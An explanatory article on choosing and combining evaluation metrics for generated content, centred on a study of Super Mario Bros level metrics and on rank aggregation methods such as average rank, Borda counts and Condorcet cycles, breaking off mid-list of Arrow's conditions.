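# Choosing evaluation metrics for generated content: combining several criteria and removing redundancy

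## Why metrics have to be chosen, and what they are chosen by

An evaluation metric for generated content is a rule that gives a number to each artefact a generator produces, such as a game level, a story, a translation or a chatbot's answer. Some metrics apply to a whole system instead of a single artefact. A metric can be as simple as the number of enemies in a level or as elaborate as a language model's rating of how well an answer reads. Metrics are easy to invent and often take little computation, so evaluators can calculate far more of them than they can report or act on, and many of the resulting numbers rise and fall together. Metric selection means deciding which few to keep.

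### Eighteen metrics and a plot with two axes

Withington and Tokarchuk (2023), in *The Right Variety*, faced this problem with 9,015 levels for the platform game *Super Mario Bros*. Nine level generators had produced 9,000 of them, and 15 came from the original game. They calculated eighteen metrics for each level. Nine describe the level's grid of tiles, such as the number of enemies, solid blocks or empty columns. The other nine come from a program that plays the level, and include the number of jumps it makes, the time it takes and the share of that time it spends on the ground.

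Researchers usually show such a collection in an expressive range plot, which uses two of the eighteen metrics as axes. Each level is a point positioned by its values for those two metrics, and points that cover much of the plot suggest varied output. Eighteen metrics allow 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 different pairs of axes. Whichever pair a researcher picks, the plot leaves out the other sixteen metrics, so levels that lie far apart on it may be almost identical in a respect that neither axis measures.

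The technique goes back to 2010, when Smith and Whitehead, in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, plotted 10,000 levels from their own generator. Their axes were linearity, which measures how closely a level's platforms follow a straight line, and leniency, which adds up gaps, enemies and other features, weighted by how much they threaten the player. The plot showed an unexpected bias towards linear levels. Smith and Whitehead attributed it to a small late change that made a component slightly more likely to appear again once it had appeared. They might have missed the bias if they had plotted two other metrics.

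Smith and Whitehead wrote that other metrics were possible, but using their pair became a habit. According to Withington and Tokarchuk, later researchers have mostly either reused a pair from earlier work without giving a reason or plotted every pair they had. The same name can also refer to different calculations. Papers have calculated leniency as a tally of hazards, as the average difficulty across all points of the level, and as the number of rewards minus the number of enemies. The plots remain in wide use, and *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) describes them as a fundamental method for evaluating generators. But *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) surveyed 86 systems and found limited consensus on how to evaluate a new one.

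### The same surplus in text

Text generation has the problem on a larger scale. Its two most common metrics are BLEU, from 2002, designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, from 2004, designed for summaries. Both measure how many words and word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. Hundreds of others now exist. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) read 110 conference papers from 2023, of which 102 evaluated a text generator. They counted 634 uses of automatic metrics under 283 names, and sorted the names into 38 families of similar metrics.

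*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger count of 6,805 distinct metric names, from 8,019 papers on natural language generation (NLG) published between 2020 and 2025. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation details from these papers. If the ratio of names to families in the smaller survey is any guide, many of the names are variants of one another. A single paper uses only a few metrics. In 50 papers that people read by hand, Yang and colleagues counted 183 metrics, or between three and four per paper on average.

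Authors usually don't say how they chose those three or four metrics. Schmidtová and colleagues found no stated reason for 76.9% of the uses. For another 10.3%, the reason was that earlier work had used the metric, and in five cases out of 634 the authors cited its agreement with human judgement. Authors are also vague about what the metrics are for. In the sample that Yang and colleagues read by hand, both annotators found a statement of the quality being measured for only 21% of the metrics.

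Yang and colleagues found the newest kind of metric, a score from a language model acting as judge, in 46% of the 2025 papers they analysed. Evaluators who use it still have to choose among many metrics, because they can ask the model to rate accuracy, helpfulness, tone or anything else, and each of these ratings is a separate metric. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, adds that these judges seem to work well in some cases and badly in others, and that many researchers never check how well the judge works in their own case.

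### Scoring artefacts and scoring metrics

Checking whether a metric works means scoring the metric itself. A rule that scores metrics is a selection criterion. Scoring metrics is separate from scoring artefacts, although both often use the same data and even the same statistics. The table compares the two operations, using invented values.

| | Metric | Selection criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | An artefact, or a system that produces artefacts | A metric, or a pair or larger set of metrics |
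| Example of a rule | Count the enemies in a level | Calculate how closely the enemy count agrees with players' ratings of difficulty |
| Example of a result | Level 12 has 7 enemies | The enemy count scores 0.6 |
| What it helps to decide | Which level or generator to use | Which metric to report |

A metric can give artefacts high scores and still be a poor choice. If every level in a collection scores as highly linear, linearity describes the levels but does little to tell them apart. Human ratings can cause confusion because they can be used both as metrics and in selection criteria. A player's rating of a level is a metric, but the agreement between such ratings and enemy counts is a selection criterion, because it evaluates enemy count as a metric. Text evaluation researchers also use "criterion" for a quality of the text, such as fluency or coherence, whereas a selection criterion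 always applies to metrics.

Text metrics are usually chosen for their agreement with human judgement, but how well a metric agrees depends on the artefacts and ratings used to test it. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of ROUGE, which has versions that count single words, pairs of words and longer sequences. A 2013 comparison on news summaries found the four-word version the strongest and the single-word version the weakest. In 2017, other researchers using a different dataset found that the single-word version agreed best with people.

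A candidate is anything scored on a selection criterion, and the candidate pool is the set of all candidates under consideration. For text, the candidates are usually single metrics. In the Mario study, they are the 153 pairs of metrics, which Withington and Tokarchuk scored on three criteria.

### Ranks, ties and Spearman's ρ

Different metrics rarely score items on the same scale. A count of enemies may run from 0 to 40 and a ratio from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.1 is trivial on the first scale but large on the second. Evaluators therefore often replace scores with ranks, with the best or highest item ranked 1, the next ranked 2, and so on. Ranks preserve the order of the items but not the size of the gaps between their scores. Tied items usually each get the average of the positions they occupy, so two items sharing second and third place both get rank 2.5.

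Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how similarly two metrics order the same items. It runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no tendency to rise or fall together, to −1 for exactly opposite orders. Here are five invented levels with two metrics:

| Level | Enemies | Rank | Jumps | Rank | Difference in rank, d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
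| B | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 12 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 30 | 1 | 19 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

The two metrics differ only in the order of neighbouring levels (A and B, D and E), so ρ is high. It would stay at 0.8 if level E had 300 enemies instead of 30, because E would still rank first. Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the values themselves, would drop from 0.72 to 0.52. Because extreme values affect ρ less, it is useful for generated content, where one extreme level can distort a whole scale.

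ρ uses only the order of values, so it detects only relationships that go steadily up or steadily down. Suppose that five levels have average heights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that a second metric is the squared distance from the middle height, which gives 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Height determines the second metric exactly. The second metric's ranks, with two ties, are 1.5, 3.5, 5, 3.5 and 1.5, and its correlation with height is ρ = 0. (The short formula above gives 0.05 here because it is exact only without ties. The full definition, which always holds, is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks.) Withington and Tokarchuk used ρ despite this limitation because it is simple and fast to calculate.

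### What a correlation between two metrics shows

A ρ of 0.9 between two metrics means that they rank these particular artefacts in nearly the same order, so someone who already has one metric will learn little about the ranking from the other. The two may still measure different things. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who combine many measurements into one index, gives an example from an index of how ready firms are for electronic business. The percentage of firms that use the Internet and the percentage that have a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003. A government might well need both figures, because the first is about access and the second is about presenting the firm to customers. The OECD advises judging double counting by what the indicators mean as well as by statistics.

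A correlation between metrics also may not carry over to new artefacts. If one generator places an enemy beside every gap, the numbers of enemies and jumps will be correlated in its levels, but that correlation may vanish in levels from a generator that places them independently. An evaluator who dropped the enemy count because of the first set of levels would then miss a real difference in the second.

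Low correlation with other metrics is an even weaker reason to choose a metric. A column of random numbers correlates with nothing, so by that standard alone it would be an ideal addition to any set. Two metrics in the Mario study come close to this. The number of places where Mario can stand (relative to the level's length) and the number of empty columns have an absolute ρ of about 0.02, so plotting them together repeats little information. But they also correlate weakly with the sixteen metrics left off the plot, and on this count Withington and Tokarchuk ranked the pair 148th of 153. Metrics can also become less relevant over time, whatever they correlate with. Language models now almost always write fluently, so Reiter considers readability less useful to evaluate than it was.

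Pairwise correlations also miss redundancy when several metrics together reproduce another that none of them matches alone. This is why there are separate measures of redundancy for whole sets of metrics.

### Why keep the set small

Every metric takes time or money. Withington and Tokarchuk needed about 12 hours on a laptop to extract the Mario metrics, with five simulated runs per level. Readers can study one plot or a short table carefully, but hardly 153 plots. And if an average includes two metrics that measure the same thing, with weights w₁ and w₂, that thing gets a weight of w₁ + w₂. The OECD warns against this double counting.

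The extra weight is easy to overlook because it arises even when all the stated weights are equal. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) gives the general rule that, in a sum of standardised measurements, those with larger positive correlations to the rest account for more of the variation in the total. *AURA* (2025), a framework for surveys that an AI system conducts as conversations, scores answers on length, specificity, self-disclosure and emotion, and reports the correlations between them. Length correlates at 0.86 with self-disclosure and at 0.66 with emotion, while specificity has a correlation below 0.3 with each of the other three.

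Suppose the four scores vary equally and each has a weight of 0.25. Each score's share of the variation in the average is then the sum of its correlations with all four scores, counting 1 for itself, divided by the total of these sums. Length's share is 2.81 / 9.68, or 29%, compared with 27% for disclosure, 25% for emotion and 19% for specificity.

*AURA* rejects equal weights for this reason and lowers length and disclosure to 0.20 each. All the freed weight goes to emotion, which rises to 0.35, while specificity stays at 0.25. Under the same assumption of equal variation, emotion's share rises to 38%, while specificity, the one score that repeats little of the others, remains at 19%. The new weights had other purposes, including more emphasis on dimensions that vary widely, but they do almost nothing to correct the low share that equal weighting gave specificity.

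## Scoring pairs of metrics on three criteria: a study of game levels

Plots that position each level by two metrics are part of a method called expressive range analysis. A generator's expressive range is the style and variety of the levels it can create. Smith and Whitehead examined it in four steps: choose metrics, generate and score many levels, plot the scores, then change the generator's settings and see how the plot shifts. When they made their generator favour enemies or flat gaps, for example, its levels became mostly linear, because neither changes the height of the ground much.

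They designed both metrics with that generator in mind. For linearity, they averaged the platforms' distances from the fitted line. The leniency weights range from −1 for a jump with no gap to 1 for a gap, an enemy or a fall. Despite their names, the metrics give higher scores to levels that are less linear and less lenient, respectively.

Researchers habitually reuse linearity and leniency together. The survey *Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios* (2024) lists the works that have used each evaluation metric in expressive range analysis. It cites 14 works for each of these two, more than for any other metric, and they are the same 14 works.

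Other researchers plot every pair of metrics, as *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2020) did for a dungeon generator. Withington and Tokarchuk object that this still includes the misleading plots, and that many plots can be harder to read than one. They accept that a designer who already cares about two particular qualities can plot those. The choice of pair matters when someone wants to show that a generator's output is varied in general, and they proposed three criteria for choosing a pair in that case.

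The criteria are based on the difference between the levels that one generator can produce and the levels that any generator for the same game could produce. An empty region in a plot may mean that this generator produces no levels there, or that no possible level would fall there. Researchers usually want to conclude that the generator is the reason, so they need axes that make the other explanation unlikely.

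### Fitness independence

Fitness measures how good an artefact is. In the Mario study it is playability, the share of a level's width that a game-playing program can cross, from 0 to 1. Withington and Tokarchuk want playable levels to be spread over the whole plot, so that a designer can steer a generator towards any region without ending up among unplayable levels.

To calculate the score, they divide each axis into 20 equal intervals between the lowest and highest values found, which gives a grid of 400 cells. They take the mean playability of the levels in each cell, and then the mean over the grid:

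fitness independence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₀₀) / 400

Here p is the mean playability in a cell. An empty cell pulls the score down, so it effectively counts as 0.

A mean cannot show how evenly playability is spread, although the metric's name implies that it measures this. In a grid of four cells, for example, the score is 0.5 if every cell contains levels with a playability of 0.5, in which case playability is independent of position. The score is also 0.5 if two cells contain perfectly playable levels and the other two are empty, in which case playability depends completely on position.

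The score also depends on how many levels there are. The Mario collection has about 22 levels per cell on average, but a collection of 200 levels could fill at most half of the 400 cells, so no pair could score above 0.5. This makes scores from collections of different sizes hard to compare. Metrics with few possible values are also limited. A count that runs from 0 to 9 can occupy only ten of the 20 columns, however varied the levels are, which puts coarse metrics at a disadvantage.

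Empty cells may result more from how the generators work than from the limits of the game. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* describes a generator that targets cells with fewer than ten levels in a plot of short Mario segments. With the loosest of three sets of rules for placing tiles, it produced a segment in 313 of 315 attempts. When it generated segments at random instead, it covered a markedly different part of the plot. Withington and Tokarchuk suggest a partial correction: using the highest playability in each cell instead of the mean, so that one good level is enough to show that the cell can contain good levels.

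Playability is a narrow measure of quality. The program that tests the levels cannot turn back, so it may fail to finish a level that a person could. In their 2024 survey of level generators, Withington and colleagues warned that any single fitness score gives only a partial view of a level's quality and can be misleading.

### Mutual correlation

The second criterion asks whether the two axes repeat each other:

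mutual correlation = 1 − |ρ(M₁, M₂)|

M₁ and M₂ are the two metrics, and the vertical bars remove the sign of ρ. The name is confusing, because a high score means a low correlation. A pair with ρ = 0.9 or −0.9 scores 0.1.

If two metrics correlate strongly, the second adds little information to the first, and the levels lie in a narrow band across the plot. Levels from different generators crowd together in that band, and much of the area outside it may be impossible to reach.

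ρ can miss a U-shaped relationship, so a bad pair of metrics can get a perfect score for mutual correlation. Height and squared distance from the middle height, which had a ρ of 0 in the earlier example, would score 1, although all the levels lie on a single U-shaped curve and none can fall elsewhere on the plot. Withington and Tokarchuk suggest smoothing splines, which fit flexible curves to the data, as a slower alternative that could find such relationships.

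### Alternative metric correlation

The third criterion concerns the metrics that the plot leaves out. Levels that spread widely over the plot may still all share the same value of an omitted metric, but this is unlikely if that metric correlates strongly with one of the axes.

In *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) used a language model to write and revise programs that generate levels, and rated each program on the validity, quality and diversity of its levels. For the platform game *Dangerous Dave*, the diversity score compared only the routes that a solver took through the levels. One version of the system produced levels that looked more alike than the other version's. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius think the diversity score was the reason, because levels with different routes counted as diverse even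 if they looked similar.

To score a pair, Withington and Tokarchuk take each metric outside the pair and calculate its ρ with both members. They keep the larger absolute value and average the results. For a pool of n metrics,

alternative metric correlation = sum over every other metric K of max(|ρ(M₁, K)|, |ρ(M₂, K)|) / (n − 2)

Here are two pairs from an invented pool of five metrics: solid tiles, jumps, enemies, average height and pipes.

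| Pair on the axes | Larger absolute ρ for each metric left out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Solid tiles and jumps | Enemies 0.4, height 0.3, pipes 0.2 | 0.9 / 3 = 0.30 |
| Enemies and height | Solid tiles 0.3, jumps 0.4, pipes 0.5 | 1.2 / 3 = 0.40 |

Enemies and height make the better pair, because they say more about the other three metrics.

A good score is only limited evidence that a pair of metrics represents those left off the plot. The best pair in the Mario study scored 0.61, and a ρ of 0.61 leaves 63% of the variation in another metric's ranks unaccounted for (1 − 0.61² = 0.63). Because the score is an average, it can also hide a metric that neither axis represents. If 15 of the 16 metrics left out had a correlation of 0.65 with one of the axes and the last had no correlation with either, the score would still be 0.609, equal to that of the second-best pair. The lowest of the 16 values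 would be more useful to an evaluator who cares about that last metric. The score can also be too low, since ρ misses U-shaped relationships and can therefore make a metric seem unrepresented when one of the axes determines it.

### The Mario experiment and its results

Withington and Tokarchuk applied the criteria to their 9,015 Mario levels. They call the nine metrics that describe the grid of tiles structural and the nine from simulated play agent-based. Robin Baumgarten's agent, which won the first Mario AI competition, played the levels, using the A* search algorithm to plan its route. Its decisions vary from run to run, so the researchers averaged the results of five runs. Playability came from the same runs, but they used it only for the first criterion, not as an axis.

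The study pooled levels from all nine generators in the hope that the mixture would approximate the full range of possible Mario levels. The paper acknowledges that few designers have nine generators for the same game. A designer with only one would be choosing axes based on the kinds of levels that generator tends to produce.

They then ranked the 153 pairs on each criterion and averaged each pair's three ranks. The pair with the best average rank, 15, combined a structural metric, density (the number of places where Mario can stand divided by the level's length), with an agent-based one, Mario's average height during the run. The worst pair was the number of solid tiles and the number of solid tiles that touch another solid tile, which can hardly differ much in a platform game.

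To look for patterns, Withington and Tokarchuk collected the top five pairs on each criterion and the top five by average rank. Pairs that combine a structural metric with an agent-based one took 15 of these 20 places. This makes intuitive sense, since agent-based metrics depend on the actions an agent takes in a level, which a tile count ignores. They suggest that researchers might benefit from choosing two axes that use different kinds of measurement, but warn that the result could be due to the particular metrics they chose.

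Mixed pairs take 15 of the 20 places, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 153 possible pairs, 9 × 9 = 81 are mixed, so they would fill about 10.6 of the 20 places by chance. The 20 places also contain only 17 distinct pairs, because the overall winner appears three times and another pair twice. Both of these are mixed, which leaves 12 mixed pairs out of 17. Drawing 17 pairs at random from the 153 would produce 12 or more mixed pairs about one time in ten. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because many of the pairs share a metric and so are not independent.

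Density appears in seven of the 20 places, while linearity, the number of rewards, the time taken and the share of time spent on the ground appear in none. The study did not test the pair of metrics most researchers use, linearity and leniency. Its version of linearity counts solid tiles with another solid tile beside them, which has little to do with fitting a line through platforms, and no metric in the pool is called leniency. The results therefore can't show whether density and average height are better axes than the usual pair.

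### How the pool shapes the third criterion

All five of the best pairs on alternative metric correlation contain a count of solid or empty tiles. This may be due more to which metrics were in the pool than to the levels. Four of the eighteen metrics count, respectively, solid tiles, solid tiles that touch another, solid tiles with a neighbour to the side, and empty tiles. Their definitions suggest that the three solid-tile counts should rise and fall nearly together and the empty-tile count should move in the opposite direction, but the study's argument does not cover how closely the four agree.

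If the inference is right, a pair that contains one of the four metrics gets credit for the other three almost automatically. If those three correlate with it at 0.95, they add 3 × 0.95 / 16 = 0.178 to the pair's score. They add 0.094 to the score of a pair whose best correlation with each of them is 0.5. The difference of 0.084 is nearly as large as the gap between the best pair in the study (0.610) and the middle one (0.518).

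The invented pool shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose it gains two variants of the solid-tile count, each with a correlation of 0.95 with the original and the same correlations as the original with every other metric. The pair of solid tiles and jumps now scores (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 5 = 0.56, up from 0.30. The pair of enemies and height falls from 0.40 to (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.36. The winning pair has changed even though the levels and the four metrics being compared are the same. A researcher could therefore make a favourite metric win by adding variants of it to the pool.

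The same repetition makes the top five pairs look more varied than they are. Two combine a tile count with the number of jumps, and two combine a tile count with the number of enemies that die, so the list may contain only three distinct combinations. The tile counts are not fully interchangeable, though, since the number of solid tiles has an absolute ρ of 0.38 with enemy deaths, compared with 0.26 for the number of solid tiles that touch another. All five pairs are also mixed, so the overlap adds to the apparent success of mixed pairs.

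The criterion treats every metric in the pool as an equally important kind of variety, so four ways of counting tiles are weighted as four kinds, much as overlapping indicators get extra weight in an average. An evaluator can reduce the problem by merging near-duplicates before scoring any pairs, or by giving each family of metrics equal weight. Either remedy requires a judgement about which differences matter, which can't be derived from the criterion. The scores for fitness independence and mutual correlation don't have this weakness, because they use only the levels and the two metrics in the pair (plus playability, for fitness independence). Their ranks still depend on which other pairs are being compared.

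### Whether the chosen plots help

Withington and Tokarchuk compared the plots of the best and worst pairs by eye. With each generator in its own colour, they found the nine generators easier to tell apart in the best pair's plot. They did not ask designers or other researchers to use the plots, so it is unknown whether a better average rank leads to better decisions. Comparing the best of 153 pairs with the worst is also an easy test. A harder test would be to give designers the best pair's plot and the customary plot of linearity and leniency, and see which helps them more to choose a generator or notice a fault like the bias that Smith and Whitehead found.

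Later researchers have cited the study more readily than they have applied it. Both of its authors contributed to *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (Hervé, Withington and colleagues), which appeared about six months later. That paper lists the study among several improvements to expressive range analysis that had not yet been adopted. Instead of choosing a pair of metrics, it combines 13 into two axes, each a weighted sum of all 13, which together retain about 65% of the variation. These axes are harder to interpret, because places in a level can shift in the same way on the plot for quite different reasons.

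*Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* cites the study as work on better metric selection, then plots density against difficulty because other researchers have widely used that pair. It defines density as the number of non-background tiles, which is closer to the solid-tile count than to the density metric that did well in the Mario study. Anyone who reuses a high-ranking pair needs to use the same formulas, because metrics with the same name can be defined differently.

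The time required may be part of the reason for the slow uptake. Calculating the criteria took about an hour and a half, on top of the time needed to extract the metrics, while plotting alone takes much less. Withington and Tokarchuk hoped that some pairs would work well across many similar games, so that other researchers could use them without repeating the analysis. That would require researchers to use games in common, but in the 2024 survey by Withington and colleagues, 47 of the 86 generators made levels for a game or format created for a single paper.

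In *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons*, Hervé, Warpefelt and Salge (2025) criticize the metrics themselves. They argue that comparisons based on common level metrics are often misleading, because few of these metrics match players' experience, and even those match it only weakly. They describe a measure of disorder applied to *Minecraft* maps before and after a program built a settlement. Untouched terrain dominated the measurement, but players' experience depended mostly on the few new houses. Such a metric could do well on all three criteria, because none of them tests whether a player would notice the difference between two levels.

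A selection method also cannot capture a quality that none of the candidate metrics measures. Mawhorter and Mawhorter (2026) make this point about exploration games in *Metrics for Exploration Games*. They consider the existing metrics for these games very rudimentary, so they design new representations of the game's space from which richer metrics can be calculated.

The difficulty grows when researchers apply the method to content other than levels. *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems* (Boucher, Smith and Telliel) proposes using expressive range analysis, which Gillian Smith co-invented, on chatbots and image generators. A level generator usually serves one game, but a chatbot may write a haiku or a recipe, and a metric that suits haiku may be meaningless for recipes. The paper also proposes including qualitative evidence, such as interviews with users summarised in word clouds.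 The three criteria could not rank such evidence, because ρ and the grid both need values that can be put in order.

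## Combining several rankings into an average rank

Average rank is one method of rank aggregation, which combines several rankings of the same candidates into one. In the Mario study, density and average height had the best average rank without coming first on any of the three criteria.

### The calculation

There are five steps:

1. Orient every criterion so that a higher score is better. This may mean changing a sign or, as with mutual correlation in the Mario study, subtracting the value from 1.
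2. Rank the candidates on each criterion, with 1 for the best.
3. Give tied candidates the mean of the positions they occupy.
4. Average each candidate's ranks.
5. Rank the candidates again by these averages, lowest first.

Withington and Tokarchuk report these results for density and average height:

| Criterion | Score | Rank among 153 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness independence | 0.496 | 3 |
| Mutual correlation | 0.985 | 3 |
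| Alternative metric correlation | 0.551 | 39 |

The average rank is (3 + 3 + 39) / 3 = 15. The next-best pair averages 22.7, so step 5 puts density and average height first, not fifteenth. Forgetting step 1 can ruin the result. If mutual correlation had kept its original direction, with high correlations ranked first, the pair would have come 151st on that criterion and averaged 64.3.

Ties can also occur among the average ranks. Brazdil and colleagues (2022), in *Metalearning Approaches for Algorithm Selection I*, average the ranks of ten classification algorithms on three datasets. Boosted decision trees rank 2, 2 and 2, and a nearest-neighbour method ranks 1, 4 and 1. Both average 2, so they share first and second place, each with a final rank of 1.5. Brazdil and colleagues suggest choosing between tied candidates at random or by another criterion, such as running time.

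### The same order as a Borda count

Average rank orders candidates the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every other candidate that the voter ranks lower. According to *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (2016), Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century member of the French Academy of Sciences, proposed the rule after criticising the Academy for counting only first choices when it chose new members.

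To apply the rule to metrics, let each criterion be a voter. Among m candidates, the one with rank r on a criterion has m − r others below it and gets m − r points. Its average over all criteria is therefore

average Borda points = m − average rank

The best Mario pair gets 150, 150 and 114 points, which average 138, or 153 − 15. Since m is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the most points always has the lowest average rank. The equation also holds for ties if a candidate gets half a point for each candidate it ties with.

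Dividing the average points by m − 1 gives the mean win rate, which is the share of other candidates that a candidate beats, averaged over the criteria. For the Mario pair this is 138 / 152, or 91%. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow* that many benchmarks rank AI models by mean win rate. This puts the models in the same order as average rank, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

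### The smallest squared differences

Average rank also has a justification that doesn't involve voting. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) gives a short proof that the mean is the closest summary of several ranks if squared differences measure closeness. Suppose that a candidate has ranks r₁, …, rₖ on k criteria, and we want the number s that minimises

(r₁ − s)² + … + (rₖ − s)²

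The slope of this sum with respect to s is −2 × [(r₁ − s) + … + (rₖ − s)], which is zero only when s is the mean of the ranks. For ranks of 3, 3 and 39, the sum is 864 at the mean, s = 15, compared with 1,296 at s = 3 and 939 at s = 20.

Sorting candidates by average rank also minimizes the total squared difference between the final order and the criteria's rankings. For any proposed order, this total equals a constant minus 2k times the sum, over all candidates, of average rank × proposed position, where k is the number of criteria. The total is smallest when this sum is largest, which happens when candidates with larger average ranks take later positions. If there are no ties, Spearman's ρ decreases in proportion to the sum of squared rank differences, so the same order also has the highest possible average ρ with the criteria.

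### What ranks keep and what they lose

Ranks are useful for combining selection criteria on different scales, just as they are for metrics. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) gives the example of sorting hotels by price and guest rating. There is no principled way to convert one into the other, but ranking hotels on each criterion only requires knowing whether higher or lower values are better.

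Ranks also limit the effect of extreme scores. In the Mario study, the pair of metrics consisting of the number of empty tiles and the longest jump came last on fitness independence with a score of 0.056, and it would have had the same rank with a score of 0. In a large pool, though, one bad rank can still raise the average a lot. A candidate that comes first on two criteria and last of 153 on the third has an average rank of 51.7.

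Averaging ranks discards the size of the differences between scores. On alternative metric correlation, the pair of density and average height scored 0.059 less than the best pair and ranked 38 places behind it. On fitness independence, a similar gap of 0.061 separates first place from sixth. The Mario pairs' top scores are much closer together on alternative metric correlation, so a small difference in score there changes a pair's rank by many more places. Evaluators who think a difference of 0.06 matters equally on both criteria should average the scores instead, but those who don't know how to compare the two scales have a better reason to use ranks.

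### Weights and medians

If some criteria matter more than others, the evaluator can multiply each rank by a weight and add the results, with weights that sum to 1. Withington and Tokarchuk weighted their three criteria equally, although they called alternative metric correlation arguably the most important. Based on their published ranks, if that criterion had a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each, their recommended pair, density and average height, would still come first, with a weighted average of 21. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, that pair would average 24.6 and rank behind the number of touching solid tiles and the number of enemies that die, which would average 22.2.

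The median rank is less sensitive than the mean to a single bad result. Brazdil and colleagues describe a comparison of the two methods on 368 machine-learning workflows and 37 datasets, in which the median did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. With only three criteria, the median is the middle rank, so it ignores the best and the worst. The pair empty tiles and longest jump ranked 153rd, 1st and 17th, which gives a median of 17 and a mean of 57. By median rank, it would beat pipes and density, which ranked 26th, 20th and 22nd and had the second-best mean of all. A median of three is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who considers a last place serious. Other rules penalise a bad score on one criterion more heavily than the mean does.

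### How extra candidates reverse a ranking

The most serious weakness of average rank is that the order of two candidates can depend on which others are in the pool. Suppose X beats Y on two criteria and loses on the third. If they are the only candidates, X leads with an average rank of 1.33 to Y's 1.67. Now add two candidates, Z and W, which come last on the first two criteria and fall between Y and X on the third. X's average rank worsens to 2 while Y's stays at 1.67, so Y now leads, even though neither X's nor Y's results have changed.

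| Candidate | Ranks in a pool of two | Average | Ranks in a pool of four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 |
| Y | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| Z | | | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| W | | | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |

Y now leads, although X's and Y's scores have not changed. Each new candidate moved X down one place on the third criterion, which added 1/3 to X's average rank, but did not change any of Y's ranks. Adding only Z would have produced a tie.

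Nobody would choose Z or W, because Y beats both on every criterion. Removing such candidates before ranking would restore X's lead here, but this doesn't always work. If Z came first on the first criterion and W on the second, neither would be removed, and Y would still overtake X.

The reversal happens because the difference between two candidates' ranks on a criterion is one more than the number of candidates between them. Average rank in effect measures how far apart two candidates are by how many others fall between them. That is reasonable if the pool is a fair sample of the possible candidates, since a gap containing many candidates is then probably large. Pools of metrics are rarely fair samples. Adding a nineteenth metric to the Mario study would create 18 new pairs, and if it were another way of counting tiles, most of these would rank close to existing pairs and widen the gaps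 around them. The earlier example with variants of the solid-tile count changed the scores on one criterion, but here the order can change even if all the existing scores stay the same.

Someone who wants a particular result can exploit this. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes a researcher who compares a new algorithm with an existing one and includes several weaker variants of the new one. Where the new algorithm wins, its variants also beat the old algorithm, which drops several places. Where the old algorithm wins, the new one comes directly behind it and loses only one place. The same method would work for someone promoting a new metric.

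### Comparing candidates two at a time

Majority comparison avoids this reversal. It puts one candidate ahead of another if it is better on more criteria, so X beats Y by two criteria to one whether or not Z and W are in the pool. The drawback is that the results may not form a ranking, as these three pairs from the Mario study show:

| Pair of metrics | Fitness independence | Mutual correlation | Alternative metric correlation | Average rank |
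|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and average height | 3 | 3 | 39 | 15 |
| Touching solid tiles and enemy deaths | 45 | 54 | 4 | 34.3 |
| Empty tiles and longest jump | 153 | 1 | 17 | 57 |

The pair of density and average height beats the pair of touching tiles and enemy deaths on the first two criteria. Touching tiles and enemy deaths beat empty tiles and longest jump on the first and third, but empty tiles and longest jump beat density and average height on the second and third. These comparisons form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. If an evaluator compared two pairs and then compared the winner with the remaining pair, the remaining pair would always win.

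The cycle also means that no pair in the Mario study beats all the others. The pair of density and average height beats 151 of the 152 other pairs, losing only to empty tiles and longest jump. That pair loses to the 16 pairs ranked above it on alternative metric correlation. Majority comparison counts last place on fitness independence as one lost criterion, the same as a narrow defeat. Average rank accounts for the size of the defeat, measured in places, and gives the more sensible answer here.

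### Arrow's theorem

No method of combining rankings escapes all of these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this around 1950 for voters choosing between policies or candidates, and the theorem applies equally to criteria that rank metrics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which for criteria become:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
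- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks X above Y, the result does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single criterion whose preference between two candidates always prevails, whatever the others show.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion orders X and Y.

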